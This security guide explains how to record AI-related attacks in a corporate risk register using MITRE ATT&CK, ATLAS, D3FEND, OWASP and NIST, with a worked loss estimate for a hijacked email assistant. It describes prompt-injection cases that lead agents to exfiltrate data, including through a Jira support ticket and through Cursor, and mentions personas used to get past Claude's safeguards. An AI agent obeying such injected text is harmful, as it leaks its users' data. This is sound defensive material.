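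After the injection, the attacker usually misuses the agent's tools. In ATLAS, this is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which MITRE called LLM Plugin Compromise until October 2025. The new name fits better because the agent already has permission to use the tool, so the attacker only has to influence what the agent does with it. Zenity lists variants such as sending emails, changing documents and updating customer records. When the tool call carries data out of the organisation, the more specific technique is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086).

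In the tool's own log, such an attack looks like an authorised agent taking a permitted action. To recognise the misuse, a defender has to see what the agent read just before the call, so the company needs to record both the agent's inputs and its tool calls and be able to match them. It can also require a person to approve risky actions. PromptRiskDB, a public copy of ATLAS data, includes a case in which an attacker hides instructions for the programming agent Cursor to send out configuration files that contain credentials. Cursor asks for the user's approval before it runs the command, which might stop the attack if the user reads the request, but people who approve many commands a day may not read each one.

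### Prompt injection in version 20 of ATT&CK

In version 19 of ATT&CK, prompt injection appeared as a detail of another technique. An entry on invisible Unicode characters, as copied by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says that attackers may use them to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. The reader sees a harmless message, but the model also receives the hidden instructions.

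Version 20 of ATT&CK has two techniques for prompt injection, Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix, Explained* (Rees) marks both as new and puts them under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. They are two of nine additions to the Enterprise matrix. The Japanese security report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) also lists exfiltration by AI agents among the new methods. Rees's matrix is a study aid for certification exams, so a team should take the exact definitions from MITRE's technique pages before changing existing register entries.

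ATLAS also puts prompt injection under Execution, which makes sense because a language model may act on the text it reads, so a sentence in an email can act like a script. However, ATLAS has one technique with three sub-techniques, while ATT&CK has two separate techniques. To convert an entry that has only the parent number, AML.T0051, to ATT&CK, someone has to read the description and work out whether the attacker typed the instructions or hid them in content. A triggered injection needs the same check, although the text will usually have come from content, making T1698 the closer match.

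The new techniques also make it easier to put an attack in the wrong register. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers used false personas to get past Claude's safeguards, which resembles direct prompt injection, but that happened on Anthropic's system. The thirty organisations the group then attacked would gain nothing by adding T1699 to their registers, because the technique would lead them to defences for a model they don't run. T1699 belongs in an entry when the model is part of the organisation's own systems, such as a customer-service chatbot that strangers can talk to.

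### A support ticket that takes over an agent

One published ATLAS case study uses both catalogues well. In June 2025, researchers from the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, which many companies use to handle support requests. Anyone outside the company can submit a ticket. When an employee asks an AI agent to help with the ticket, the agent has the employee's access to internal data and may carry out any instructions the ticket contains. PromptRiskDB classes the case as an exercise, so it is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often anyone tries it.

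PromptRiskDB lists the case under AML.T0093 and indirect prompt injection. The other assignments below are illustrative.

| Stage | ATLAS number | Is an ordinary ATT&CK number enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker searches the web for companies with a public support portal | Not needed | Yes, T1593 (Search Open Websites/Domains) |
| The attacker submits a ticket that contains instructions | AML.T0093 (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application) | No |
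| An employee asks the agent to handle the ticket, and it follows the instructions | AML.T0051.001 (Indirect) | Only since version 20, which has T1698 |
| The agent collects information from other tickets | AML.T0085.001 (AI Agent Tools) | Partly, T1213 (Data from Information Repositories) |
| The agent posts the information where the attacker can read it | AML.T0086 (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) | Only since version 20, with its entry for exfiltration by AI agents |

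The second stage is the easiest to get wrong. ATLAS technique AML.T0093 describes it more accurately than ATT&CK's T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, which is for attackers who exploit a weakness in an internet-facing system. Here the portal works as intended, since its purpose is to accept text from strangers, and a team that recorded T1190 would look for a patch that doesn't exist. PromptRiskDB shows no mitigation linked to AML.T0093, so the team will have to look for defences at the later stages.

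At the fourth stage, T1213 correctly covers the theft of information from a shared business system. It doesn't show that an agent collected the information under an employee's permissions, which matters for the response. The company could restrict the employee's access to old tickets, but it would probably do better to limit the agent's access to the ticket it is working on.

If the attack went further, ordinary ATT&CK IDs would be enough again. For example, if one of the stolen tickets contained a password and the attacker logged in with it, that step would be T1078, which entry 14 already covers.

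The steps in the scenario have different maturity grades. PromptRiskDB lists LLM Prompt Injection as realized and AML.T0093 as demonstrated. A register that gives the whole scenario one grade should use the lower one, or it will imply that attackers have already carried out every step.

### One event with two numbers

The third stage of the Jira case can now have two technique numbers, AML.T0051.001 and T1698, although it was a single event. If a company's register has three entries that involve indirect prompt injection, each with both numbers, a chart that counts technique numbers will show six attacks instead of three. If the board uses that chart to decide how much to spend on each type of attack, it will give prompt injection twice the weight it should.

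The company can prevent this by counting each step in an attack once, under one technique ID. Any equivalent ID from the other catalogue goes in a separate cross-reference column that charts exclude from their totals. Two IDs are equivalent if removing one still leaves every step recorded; otherwise, both count. In the Jira case, T1698 can be removed because AML.T0051.001 records the same step. AML.T0086 has to stay because removing it would leave the theft unrecorded, even though the same ticket caused both steps.

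Where both catalogues describe the step equally well, I'd count the ATT&CK ID, because most of the register already uses ATT&CK and this keeps its charts complete. I'd count the ATLAS ID where only ATLAS has a suitable entry. An organisation that mainly builds AI systems might reasonably default to ATLAS instead. Either approach works as long as everyone who fills in the register uses the same one.

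The cross-reference is still worth including because it leads to ATLAS's case studies and mitigations, and because some suppliers describe their products in ATLAS terms. For example, *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, a page in the documentation for the AI agent OpenClaw, records direct prompt injection as AML.T0051.000 and lists the affected components, current mitigations and residual risk. A company that uses OpenClaw can find this page from the ATLAS number but not from T1699 alone.

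The cross-reference column also keeps reports comparable from year to year. Entries from before October 2026 could only use the ATLAS number. If the company switches to T1698 this winter without recording that the two are equivalent, next year's report will appear to show one attack ending and a different one starting. The July data file doesn't include the pairing because it is older than version 20, so the company has to record it by hand or take it from a later ATLAS release.

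### What the OWASP lists and NIST AI 100-2 add

ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what attackers do, while OWASP's lists describe an application's weaknesses, which are closer to what its owner can fix. The current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency. Next come risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in how an application stores and looks up text as vectors, and careless handling of model output.

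*Excessive agency* is the most useful of these for entry 15. Coker gives its main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An assistant that the company bought to summarise mail has too much functionality if it can also forward mail, and too much autonomy if it can do so without asking. T1698 describes how the attack arrives but not why the company loses its invoices, so the register could have a column for the weakness beside the technique.

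OWASP's entries don't correspond exactly to those in the attack catalogues, even where the names match. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, includes users who accidentally trigger unexpected behaviour, and Coker's account of the new edition also covers input from legitimate users. Such accidents don't belong under T1698 or T1699 because there is no adversary. Misinformation, in seventh place, often has no attacker either. The OWASP lists are therefore useful for some risks that ATT&CK and ATLAS leave out, but an OWASP label shouldn't automatically get a technique number.

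The ranking is also a poor estimate of likelihood. Practitioners put prompt injection first, yet OWASP says it wouldn't make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to the work teams do to stop injections, which means fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be true, but the incident count would look the same if attackers seldom used the method. Expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

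OWASP's separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* breaks agent problems down further, with entries for an attacker changing an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. Companies that run several agents will probably find it more useful than the single heading of excessive agency. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) includes mappings to this list and to ATLAS, so a team that starts from a weakness can use them to find the corresponding attack.

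NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks on AI by features such as the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model and the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. Many of its classes come from academic research, and it can include attacks that no one has used against a real company. Like the two catalogues, it distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection, as IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* explains. *Prompt Injection*, an online comparison of several schemes, lists ATLAS's AML.T0051 alongside NIST's NISTAML.018 and CWE-1427, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses. The NIST and CWE labels belong in the cross-reference column.

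Noting what the attacker knows, as NIST does, can improve the description of a risk. Some attacks require a copy of the model's parameters, while others need only its answers. If the company rents its model from a provider that keeps the parameters secret, an outsider would have to steal them before trying an attack that requires them. If it runs a model that anyone can download, the attacker can get the same parameters and test the attack on a private copy first.

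## Finding defences through D3FEND

Once a register entry has a technique number, its owner can look up defences for that technique. ATT&CK's pages give some advice. D3FEND produces a separate list by matching attacks with defences that act on the same parts of a computer system. This list is useful for an ordinary attack, such as a malicious email attachment, but D3FEND returns nothing for the prompt injection in entry 15, so the owner has to look elsewhere.

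### How D3FEND connects an attack to a defence

D3FEND links attack techniques to defences through *digital artifacts*, such as files, processes and login sessions. MITRE's *Digital Artifact* defines the term broadly, as any information-bearing object that is a digital computer system or is encoded for use with one. The definition includes even a summary of changes to other artifacts.

D3FEND's maintainers record which artifacts each attack technique and each defensive technique acts on. If an attack and a defence share an artifact, D3FEND infers that the defence may be relevant. For example, a malicious attachment arrives as inbound mail and a mail filter inspects inbound mail, so the filter becomes a candidate without anyone entering the pair by hand. The security blog Trackr.Live calls the mapping "derived rather than asserted". MITRE's *D3FEND Ontology Resources* offers the inferred relationships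 as separate data files because the stored model doesn't contain all of them.

The rule is short when written as a set. If A(x) is the set of artifacts that technique x acts on, the candidate defences for an attack technique t are:

D(t) = { d : A(d) ∩ A(t) ≠ ∅ }

D(t) contains every defence d that shares at least one artifact with t. D3FEND arranges artifacts in a hierarchy, so two artifacts must also count as shared when one is a broader or narrower version of the other. For example, a defence that inspects all network traffic also inspects mail.

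Each link in the graph has a verb, such as *produces*, *accesses*, *enumerates* or *erases*. MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* lists new verbs added as the catalogue has grown, including *jams* for attacks on radio signals. Artifacts are also linked to each other, as when one *contains* or *carries* another. The formula does not use the verb, so a file yields the same candidate defences for an attack that copies it as for one that deletes it, although restoring a saved copy helps only against deletion.

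D3FEND groups its defences under tactics, as ATT&CK does with attacks. The tactics include Harden, Detect, Isolate, Evict and Restore. Updating software hardens a system before an attack, analysing files can detect one, cutting a machine off from the network isolates it, and locking a stolen account evicts the intruder. The tactic is worth copying into the register along with the defence, because an owner whose defences all come under Detect will learn about attacks but not stop them.

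### A malicious attachment

Suppose the company adds entry 16, in which an outsider emails the accounts department a malicious file disguised as an invoice. The ATT&CK technique is Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001). In the November 2024 version of D3FEND, MITRE linked this technique to an artifact called Inbound Internet Mail Traffic, with the verb *produces*. In the same version, MITRE's *Phishing* linked the parent technique, T1566, to the artifact File. The fake invoice is a file that arrives by mail, so the owner should look at defences for both artifacts.

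Applying the rule by hand to some of D3FEND's techniques gives candidates like these:

| Candidate defence | Shared artifact | What it could do about the fake invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound Traffic Filtering (D3-ITF) | Mail traffic | Block mail from unwanted sources |
| Network Traffic Analysis (D3-NTA) | Mail traffic | Look for suspicious patterns in arriving mail |
| File Hashing (D3-FH) | File | Recognise a file already known to be malicious |
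| File Content Rules (D3-FCR) | File | Search the file for suspicious content |
| Dynamic Analysis (D3-DA) | File | Open the file in a test environment and watch what it does |
| File Encryption (D3-FE) | File | Very little |

File Encryption qualifies because it acts on files, but it protects the company's own files. It does not stop an accountant from opening the invoice, though it may limit the damage if an intruder later steals the company's files. A common artifact such as File will produce many candidates like this, so someone who understands the attack has to review the list.

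Knowing the attacker's usual methods helps the company choose defences. In ATT&CK, MITRE's *Phishing* notes that the email may explain how to open a zip file whose encryption keeps defences at the edge of the network from reading the contents. If that happens here, a filter that inspects mail on arrival can't open the file. File Content Rules or Dynamic Analysis could still work on the employee's computer once the employee has typed in the password. The company would probably want one defence at the mail server and another on the computer.

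File Hashing is weaker than its place in the table suggests. It compares a file's fingerprint with those of known malicious files, and even a small change to the file gives it a new fingerprint. About two-thirds of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study were used to seek help with writing malware. If an attacker can easily produce a new version for each victim, a list of old fingerprints is unlikely to catch it. D3FEND would still link the attack to File Hashing, because both act on a file.

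The search also has to cover what happens after the email arrives. According to the ATT&CK page, the malicious file either exploits a vulnerability or runs directly once someone opens it. Software Update (D3-SU) can close the vulnerability, and Executable Allowlisting (D3-EAL), which lets only approved programs run, can stop the file from running. Both act on the employee's computer, so an owner who looks only at mail traffic could miss them. ATT&CK has a separate technique, User Execution, for the employee opening the file. Looking up each step of the scenario gives a better list of defences than looking up only the number in the technique column.

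MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* lists a tool that speeds this up, the ATT&CK Extractor, which finds technique numbers in pasted text and recommends possible countermeasures. A team can run a whole register through it at once. However, the output can be mistaken for a finished answer. If the team pastes all the recommendations into the response column, the register will describe defences the company may never have bought.

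An inferred link shows only that a defence is relevant to an attack. It doesn't show how often the defence works, what it costs or whether this company has installed it. D3FEND's drawing tool, D3FEND CAD, can display an attack's likelihood and impact, but the user has to supply both values.

The candidates for entry 16 should therefore go in a working list first. The owner can then mark each one as installed, planned or rejected, and give a reason. Only the installed and planned ones belong in the response column.

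### Indirect prompt injection

The same search fails for entry 15, the hijacked email assistant (AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS). In August 2026 D3FEND listed no artifacts for it, and on 25 October it still showed only a notice asking readers to contribute some. Without artifacts for the attack, A(t) is empty, so D(t) is also empty, regardless of how many good defences against prompt injection exist.

Two related MITRE ATLAS entries have the same gap. They are the parent technique, *LLM Prompt Injection*, and *LLM Prompt Crafting* (AML.T0065), which covers attackers who refine a prompt until it reliably gets past a model's defences. By contrast, MITRE's *Spearphishing Attachment* has a graph of relationships that readers can click through.

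Judging from the change log, the gap appears to cover much more of ATLAS. In December 2025 MITRE loaded ATLAS techniques into D3FEND, together with ATT&CK's techniques for industrial control systems and those of SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. By the end of July 2026 it had added artifact links for the industrial techniques numbered T0800 to T0895 and expanded the SPARTA links several times. For ATLAS, the log lists a newer version of the catalogue in July but no artifact links.

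This looks like a backlog. The industrial techniques waited about seven months for their links, and MITRE may have had other priorities. For now, though, the website can mislead people into thinking ATLAS is as well connected as the rest, because since July they have been able to search ATLAS in D3FEND and export its matrix alongside ATT&CK's.

A company can check which AI entries in its register have inferred defences by searching for their ATLAS numbers in D3FEND's inferred relationships, which are available as a spreadsheet file. A number that doesn't appear in the file has no inferred defences. Checking twenty entries takes a few minutes, and repeating the search after each D3FEND release will show any changes.

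Switching to the new ATT&CK numbers doesn't help yet. The latest release in D3FEND's change log is version 1.6.0, from 31 August 2026, and the most recent ATT&CK update listed there is to version 19. ATT&CK version 20, which added T1698 and T1699 for prompt injection, came out six weeks later. MITRE took about three months to load version 19, so a similar delay would bring the new techniques into D3FEND in January 2027. Even then, they may arrive without artifacts, since Generate Content (T1683), which was new in version 19, still has none.

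It isn't obvious which artifact MITRE should choose. D3FEND already has one for inbound mail, and linking AML.T0051.001 to it would give entry 15 the same mail defences as the fake invoice in entry 16. Most would be of little use, because the stranger's message contains ordinary sentences, with no attachment to compare with known malware and no program to run in a test environment. Blocking the sender would work only if the company already had reason to distrust them.

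Artifacts for the text a model receives and for an agent's request to use a tool would match the problem more closely. D3FEND would also need defences that act on these artifacts, such as checking a tool request against what the user asked for. Without such defences, the attack would be linked to an artifact, but a search would still return no defences. MITRE has made this kind of gap visible since January 2022 by showing artifacts on attack pages even if no defence shares them.

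Until then, the owner can start from an artifact instead of an attack technique. In D3FEND CAD, a user draws the parts of a system, gives each one a D3FEND type and asks for related defences. The company could draw the incoming email, the assistant's account and the outgoing email. The tool would then suggest ways to protect accounts and control outgoing traffic. These are sensible places to look, since the harm in entry 15 occurs when the invoices leave.

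### Mitigations and controls from other lists

ATT&CK has its own mitigations, whose IDs begin with M. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* gives the D3FEND equivalents. For entry 14, Multi-factor Authentication (M1032) maps to the D3FEND technique of the same name, D3-MFA. Other mitigations are much broader. Behavior Prevention on Endpoint (M1040) maps to eight techniques, including User Geolocation Logon Pattern Analysis, which can detect that someone has signed in from two distant places.

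Seven of the 42 mitigations in the table have no D3FEND technique. MITRE puts four of them outside D3FEND's scope: user training, threat intelligence programmes, remote data storage and data backup. For example, training accountants to confirm unusual invoices by phone is a reasonable defence for entry 16, and the owner should record it even though it has no D3FEND number.

Some of the gaps in the table are out of date. For advice to application developers, the table lists source code hardening as planned for a future release, but MITRE added such techniques in version 1.0, in December 2024, according to the change log. When the table has no match, it is worth searching D3FEND directly before leaving the column empty.

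ATT&CK's mitigations can help against prompt injection only in a general way. Enterprise has 44 of them, and MITRE lists no new ones for version 20, so any that apply to T1698 predate that technique. One that fits entry 15 is Disable or Remove Feature or Program (M1042), which the company can apply by switching off the assistant's ability to forward mail outside. The mapping table maps M1042 to three D3FEND techniques. Two of them, System Call Filtering and Executable Denylisting, restrict what programs may do on a computer and would not affect a permitted email. The third, Application Configuration Hardening (D3-ACH), describes changing the assistant's settings well.

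So the register can include a D3FEND number for entry 15, but the owner should note in the entry that the match is their own judgment. Otherwise a later reader may assume that D3FEND links D3-ACH to prompt injection and trust the match too much.

ATLAS mitigations are a more natural source because MITRE wrote them for attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection* lists six mitigations for AML.T0051. In ATLAS, a person attaches a mitigation to a technique as advice. This is better evidence that a defence is useful than a shared artifact, but it doesn't measure how well the defence works. The owner also has to check each of the six against entry 15, because the parent technique includes direct injection. For example, advice about what strangers may type to a public chatbot is irrelevant to an assistant that only employees can talk to.

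MITRE's Secure AI project has started work on the missing measurement. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. The project plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for simulating attacks. Unlike a catalogue, a test like this could show the company whether the assistant still forwards an invoice after someone has changed its settings.

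Many organisations already have to use NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1566.001 Spearphishing Attachment Mappings* links controls from the catalogue to the attack in entry 16. These include Information Flow Enforcement (AC-4), Continuous Monitoring (CA-7) and Baseline Configuration (CM-2), each with the relation "Protects". The mapping uses ATT&CK version 12.1, so it can't include the new prompt-injection techniques. MITRE also maps SP 800-53 Revision 5 to D3FEND.

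AC-4 is the obvious choice for entry 15, since the company wants to control where the assistant can send information. But AC-4 doesn't specify which destinations to allow. One company might meet it by banning all outside forwarding, and another by allowing forwarding to known suppliers. Continuous Monitoring is even vaguer and could apply to almost any attack in the register.

These are the results for the email assistant:

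| Source | What it offers for entry 15 | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| D3FEND's inference | No candidates | No |
| ATT&CK mitigations, converted to D3FEND | M1042 and D3-ACH, matched by hand | Yes, for switching off outside forwarding |
| ATLAS mitigations | Six for the parent technique | Probably, after checking each one |
| SP 800-53 | AC-4, matched by hand | Yes, but someone has to write the actual rule |

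The most useful part of the response is still a rule against forwarding mail outside the company, which OWASP had already suggested without an identifier. The identifiers D3-ACH and AC-4 help other people find the entry and let an auditor compare it with the company's other controls.

### ISADM, a method for banks

Looking up defences one technique at a time is manageable for three entries, but a bank may have hundreds. *ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for an entire system. It combines ATT&CK and D3FEND with STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE starts from the system's parts rather than from what attackers do, which is the starting point of ATT&CK.

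The procedure has these steps:

1. Define the scope and the security objectives.
2. Draw how data flows through the system, and use STRIDE to list the threats to each part.
3. Use threat intelligence to find the ATT&CK techniques that attackers use against banks.
4. Score the techniques, mainly by how often they occur.
5. Set a threshold, based on how much risk the bank will accept, and keep the techniques above it.
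6. Identify the ATT&CK tactics that correspond to the STRIDE threats.
7. Map them to the STRIDE results, for the whole system or one subsystem at a time.
8. List the techniques that need a defence.
9. Look up defences for them in D3FEND.
10. Write the countermeasures and recommendations.

Steps 4 to 7 repeat for each subsystem. The resulting table links a part of the bank, such as a payment server, to an attack technique and then to a defence. Hasan and colleagues mention earlier projects that combined ATT&CK and D3FEND for medical devices and for ships' control systems. Their main addition is the scoring, which estimates likelihood from a technique's frequency and adjusts it for impact and expert opinion.

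Hasan and colleagues demonstrate ISADM on a fictitious bank with cash machines, branches, a central office and payment gateways, and apply it to real incidents in the financial sector. These case studies are evidence that a team can follow the steps and recognise known attacks in the output. To show that the chosen defences reduce losses, someone would have to compare banks that use the method with banks that don't, or at least test the defences. When comparing ISADM with other methods, Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative metrics need logs or tests and that ISADM depends on D3FEND's coverage. They also leave fully determining risk outside the paper's scope.

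ISADM wasn't designed for AI, and it would be hard to apply to entry 15 at several points. Its analysis mostly leaves out the fictitious bank's cloud services because they vary so much, but many companies would run their email assistant in the cloud. At step 9, D3FEND has no defence for indirect prompt injection. Hasan and colleagues expect such gaps and recommend using the closest match and an analyst's judgment, which is how the company chose D3-ACH.

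The entry might not reach step 9. T1698 has been in ATT&CK only since October 2026, so few reports of real attacks can have used the number yet. A score based mainly on frequency would put the entry near the bottom, and the threshold in step 5 could remove it before anyone looked for a defence. Expert review or the STRIDE analysis in step 2 might keep it in. Under STRIDE, an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can send invoices out of the company poses an obvious risk of information disclosure, whatever the attack statistics show.

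## Turning a mapping into a scored register entry

ISADM scores attack techniques, but a risk register needs a score for the loss a company might suffer. Technique IDs show how an attacker would cause that loss, but not how large or likely it is. Each entry should therefore describe a scenario that ends in a loss and include the technique IDs as details.

### One scenario, several techniques

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) divides a risk description into four parts: an asset, a threat to it, a weakness that lets the threat succeed, and the consequence. NIST lists ATT&CK as a source of ideas about threats and suggests it can also prompt questions about weaknesses. A team has to work out the assets and consequences for itself.

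In entry 15, the asset is the company's invoices, and the threat is an outsider who emails instructions to the assistant. The weakness is that the assistant can send mail outside the company without approval. The consequence is the cost of investigating the leak and dealing with the affected customers. T1698, Indirect Prompt Injection, covers only part of the threat.

An entry containing only "T1698" would be too vague to score. An injected email could make the assistant send out invoices, delete next week's meetings, or put a false bank account number in a reply to a customer. These events have different impacts and probably different owners.

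Scenarios and techniques don't match one to one either. Entry 15 uses at least three techniques: T1698 when the assistant follows the instructions, AML.T0085.001 when it collects the invoices with its tools, and AML.T0086 when it sends them out. T1078, Valid Accounts, fits entry 14, in which an intruder copies customer records, but it would fit equally well in an entry about a former employee who logs in and changes payroll details. If T1078 had its own row, the company would have to give both scenarios the same likelihood and impact.

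### The register's columns

The NIST template's twelve columns cover the risk, its current assessment and the response. A register that uses the attack and defence catalogues needs five more:

| Added column | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Catalogue versions | The release of each catalogue that the team used |
| Technique numbers | One for each step of the scenario, with equivalents from other catalogues marked as cross-references |
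| Defence numbers | Identifiers for defences that the company has installed or planned, with a note if someone matched them by hand |
| Evidence | What shows that the attack works, and where the estimates come from |
| Role of AI | Attacker's tool, target, or source of the failure |

The evidence column needs to show the support for both the attack and its estimated frequency. An attack can be well demonstrated even when its estimated frequency is a wild guess, and a reader who sees only the demonstration may trust the estimate too much. If the attacker used AI as a tool, the last column can also record how autonomously it worked.

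In the NIST template, likelihood and impact describe the risk before the planned response. Quinn and colleagues suggest that organisations can also record the *residual risk*, which remains after the response. It is worth a column here because it shows what the company expects its spending on the response to achieve. Once the response is in place, the residual risk becomes the starting point for the next review.

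The reasoning behind the figures won't fit in a table cell. Quinn and colleagues recommend a separate *risk detail record* for assumptions, schedules and the people involved, so the register remains a summary.

### The email assistant's entry in full

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 hostile messages a year reach mailboxes that the assistant reads, and that it follows the instructions in 10% of them. In half of those cases it can send the data out, because the company's existing restrictions stop the rest. In 60% of the cases where it can, nobody notices in time to prevent the loss. Each loss costs $50,000. The calculation is:

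40 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 1.2 losses a year

1.2 × $50,000 = $60,000 a year

Each percentage applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. For example, the 60% is the share of *successful transfers* that go unnoticed, which could be quite different from the share of all 40 messages that go unnoticed.

NIST calls the $50,000 the *single loss expectancy* and the $60,000 the *annualized loss expectancy*. The 1.2 must be a frequency rather than a probability because it is greater than one. Quinn and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying a loss by its probability, which works for an event that can happen at most once a year. For entry 15, the likelihood column should contain "1.2 a year". If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%.

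The simplest response is to stop the assistant from sending anything outside the company. Suppose that the accounts department relies on it to answer suppliers, so the company instead requires an employee to approve each outgoing message. This reduces the 50% to 5%:

40 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.12 losses a year, or $6,000

The full entry would then look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 15 |
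| Priority | High until approval is in place |
| Risk description | An outsider hides instructions in an email; the staff email assistant follows them and sends invoices to the outsider, and the company has to investigate and compensate customers |
| Risk category | Access Control |
| Likelihood | 1.2 losses a year |
| Impact | $50,000 for each loss |
| Exposure | $60,000 a year |
| Response type | Mitigate |
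| Response cost | $5,000 a year in staff time |
| Response description | An employee approves every message the assistant wants to send outside the company |
| Owner | Head of IT operations |
| Status | Open, approval planned |
| Residual risk | 0.12 losses a year, $6,000 |
| Catalogue versions | ATT&CK 20, ATLAS 2026.07, D3FEND 1.6.0 |
| Technique numbers | T1698, AML.T0085.001, AML.T0086; cross-reference AML.T0051.001 |
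| Defence numbers | D3-ACH and AC-4, both matched by hand |
| Evidence | Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack through support tickets; no known case at this company; staff estimated all frequencies and costs |
| Role of AI | Target |

"Mitigate" is one of four response types in the template. The company could also accept the risk, transfer part of it to an insurer, or avoid it by removing the assistant. M1042, the ATT&CK mitigation for disabling a feature, no longer belongs in the entry because the feature stays on.

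The response cost is based on 5,000 outgoing messages a year, one minute to check each, and staff time at $60 an hour. By this estimate, spending $5,000 would give a reduction of $54,000.

But the 5% may be too low. The assistant follows four hostile messages a year and could send data out in two of those cases, so employees would have to spot about two bad requests among 5,000 good ones. To get from 50% to 5%, they have to catch nine out of ten. If they get bored and catch only half, the residual loss is $30,000. The approval would still be worth its cost, but the company might do better to require it only for messages with attachments or new recipients, so employees have fewer requests to read.

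The 60% of remaining transfers assumed to go unnoticed may change too. A request that fools the person approving it probably also looks normal in the logs. If 90% went unnoticed, the residual loss would be $9,000 instead of $6,000. Changing one factor in a calculation like this can affect the later ones, so they need to be rechecked.

### Counting the same loss three times

Suppose the company had given each technique its own entry: one for the injection, one for collecting the invoices and one for sending them out. Each owner would record the same leak at $60,000 a year. The register would then total 3.6 losses and $180,000 a year, although the company expects only 1.2 losses and $60,000.

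The error also overstates the value of the risk response. After the company introduces approval, each of the three entries falls to $6,000, so the register shows a saving of $162,000 when the true saving is $54,000. A control that costs $100,000 a year would appear worthwhile but lose the company $46,000 a year.

Dividing the $60,000 equally among the three entries would correct the total but understate the value of stopping each step. The attacker needs all three steps, so a defence that reliably stops any one of them prevents the whole loss. An owner who sees only $20,000 might reject a $30,000 defence that would save $60,000.

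Counting each step once, as in the ATLAS discussion, keeps charts of techniques accurate. For financial figures, the company has to count each *scenario* once, however many steps it has.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, take this approach. They built nine models of attacks in which the attacker uses AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model is one scenario with one annual loss, and ATT&CK's tactics are steps within it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chance of overall success is:

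P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on stand for success at each step. The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance of succeeding at step two after succeeding at step one.

Murray and colleagues omit a tactic's term if failing at that tactic would not stop the attack. They sometimes set the success rate for Reconnaissance to 100%, because an attacker who fails there never launches the attack, and the number of attempts already accounts for this. They also omit Defense Evasion in some models, where the success rates of the other steps already reflect how well the attacker avoids the defences.

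This prevents double counting in the opposite direction, which makes a risk look too small. In entry 15, the 40 messages are those that reached a mailbox, so they already exclude any the mail filter blocked. If the company multiplied again by the share that gets past the filter, say 50%, it would wrongly halve the estimated loss.

Some scenarios give the attacker more than one route. Suppose the assistant can also open web links, and an attacker can use a link to carry data out in 20% of cases. If the two routes are independent and the attacker can try both, Murray and colleagues would combine them like this:

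0.50 + 0.20 − (0.50 × 0.20) = 0.60

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where both routes work. The annual loss becomes $72,000. More importantly, approval of outgoing mail does nothing about the links, so the combined chance falls only to 24%, and the residual loss is $28,800 instead of $6,000. When an entry has a second technique number, the owner should therefore check whether it is another step in the same route or a separate route.

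Losses can also overlap between scenarios. A criminal might use the stolen invoices to send convincing fake ones to the company's customers. Quinn and colleagues want a scenario's total to include such secondary losses, because leaving them out understates the impact. If the register also has an entry for invoice fraud, the company should include the cost in only one of the two entries and refer to it in the other.

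### Finding a likelihood

None of the catalogues contains the 40, the 10% or any other likelihood in entry 15, and you can't get a likelihood by counting their examples or copying their maturity grades.

The exposure figure has to come from people's estimates, as one of NIST's worked examples shows. A company learns that a group of attackers is targeting its industry with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Its earlier work with ATT&CK helps it find the systems at risk. It then polls its security leaders, who estimate a 50% to 70% chance of an attack on the payroll system and expect a successful attack to cost about $2 million. NIST records an exposure of 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million.

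That calculation leaves out the chance that an attack succeeds. It multiplies the chance of an attack by the cost of a successful one, so it assumes that every attack succeeds. In another example, NIST multiplies a 70% chance that a ransomware group will attack health records by a 30% chance that the attack will succeed, which gives 21%. If only 30% of attacks on the payroll system succeeded, the exposure would be $360,000. Writing the steps out, as in entry 15, makes an omission like this easier to notice.

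One contributor to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guesses that experts would give a better estimate if asked directly about the outcome instead of about each step leading to it. They may know things that don't fit under any single technique, and small errors at each step can multiply into a large one.

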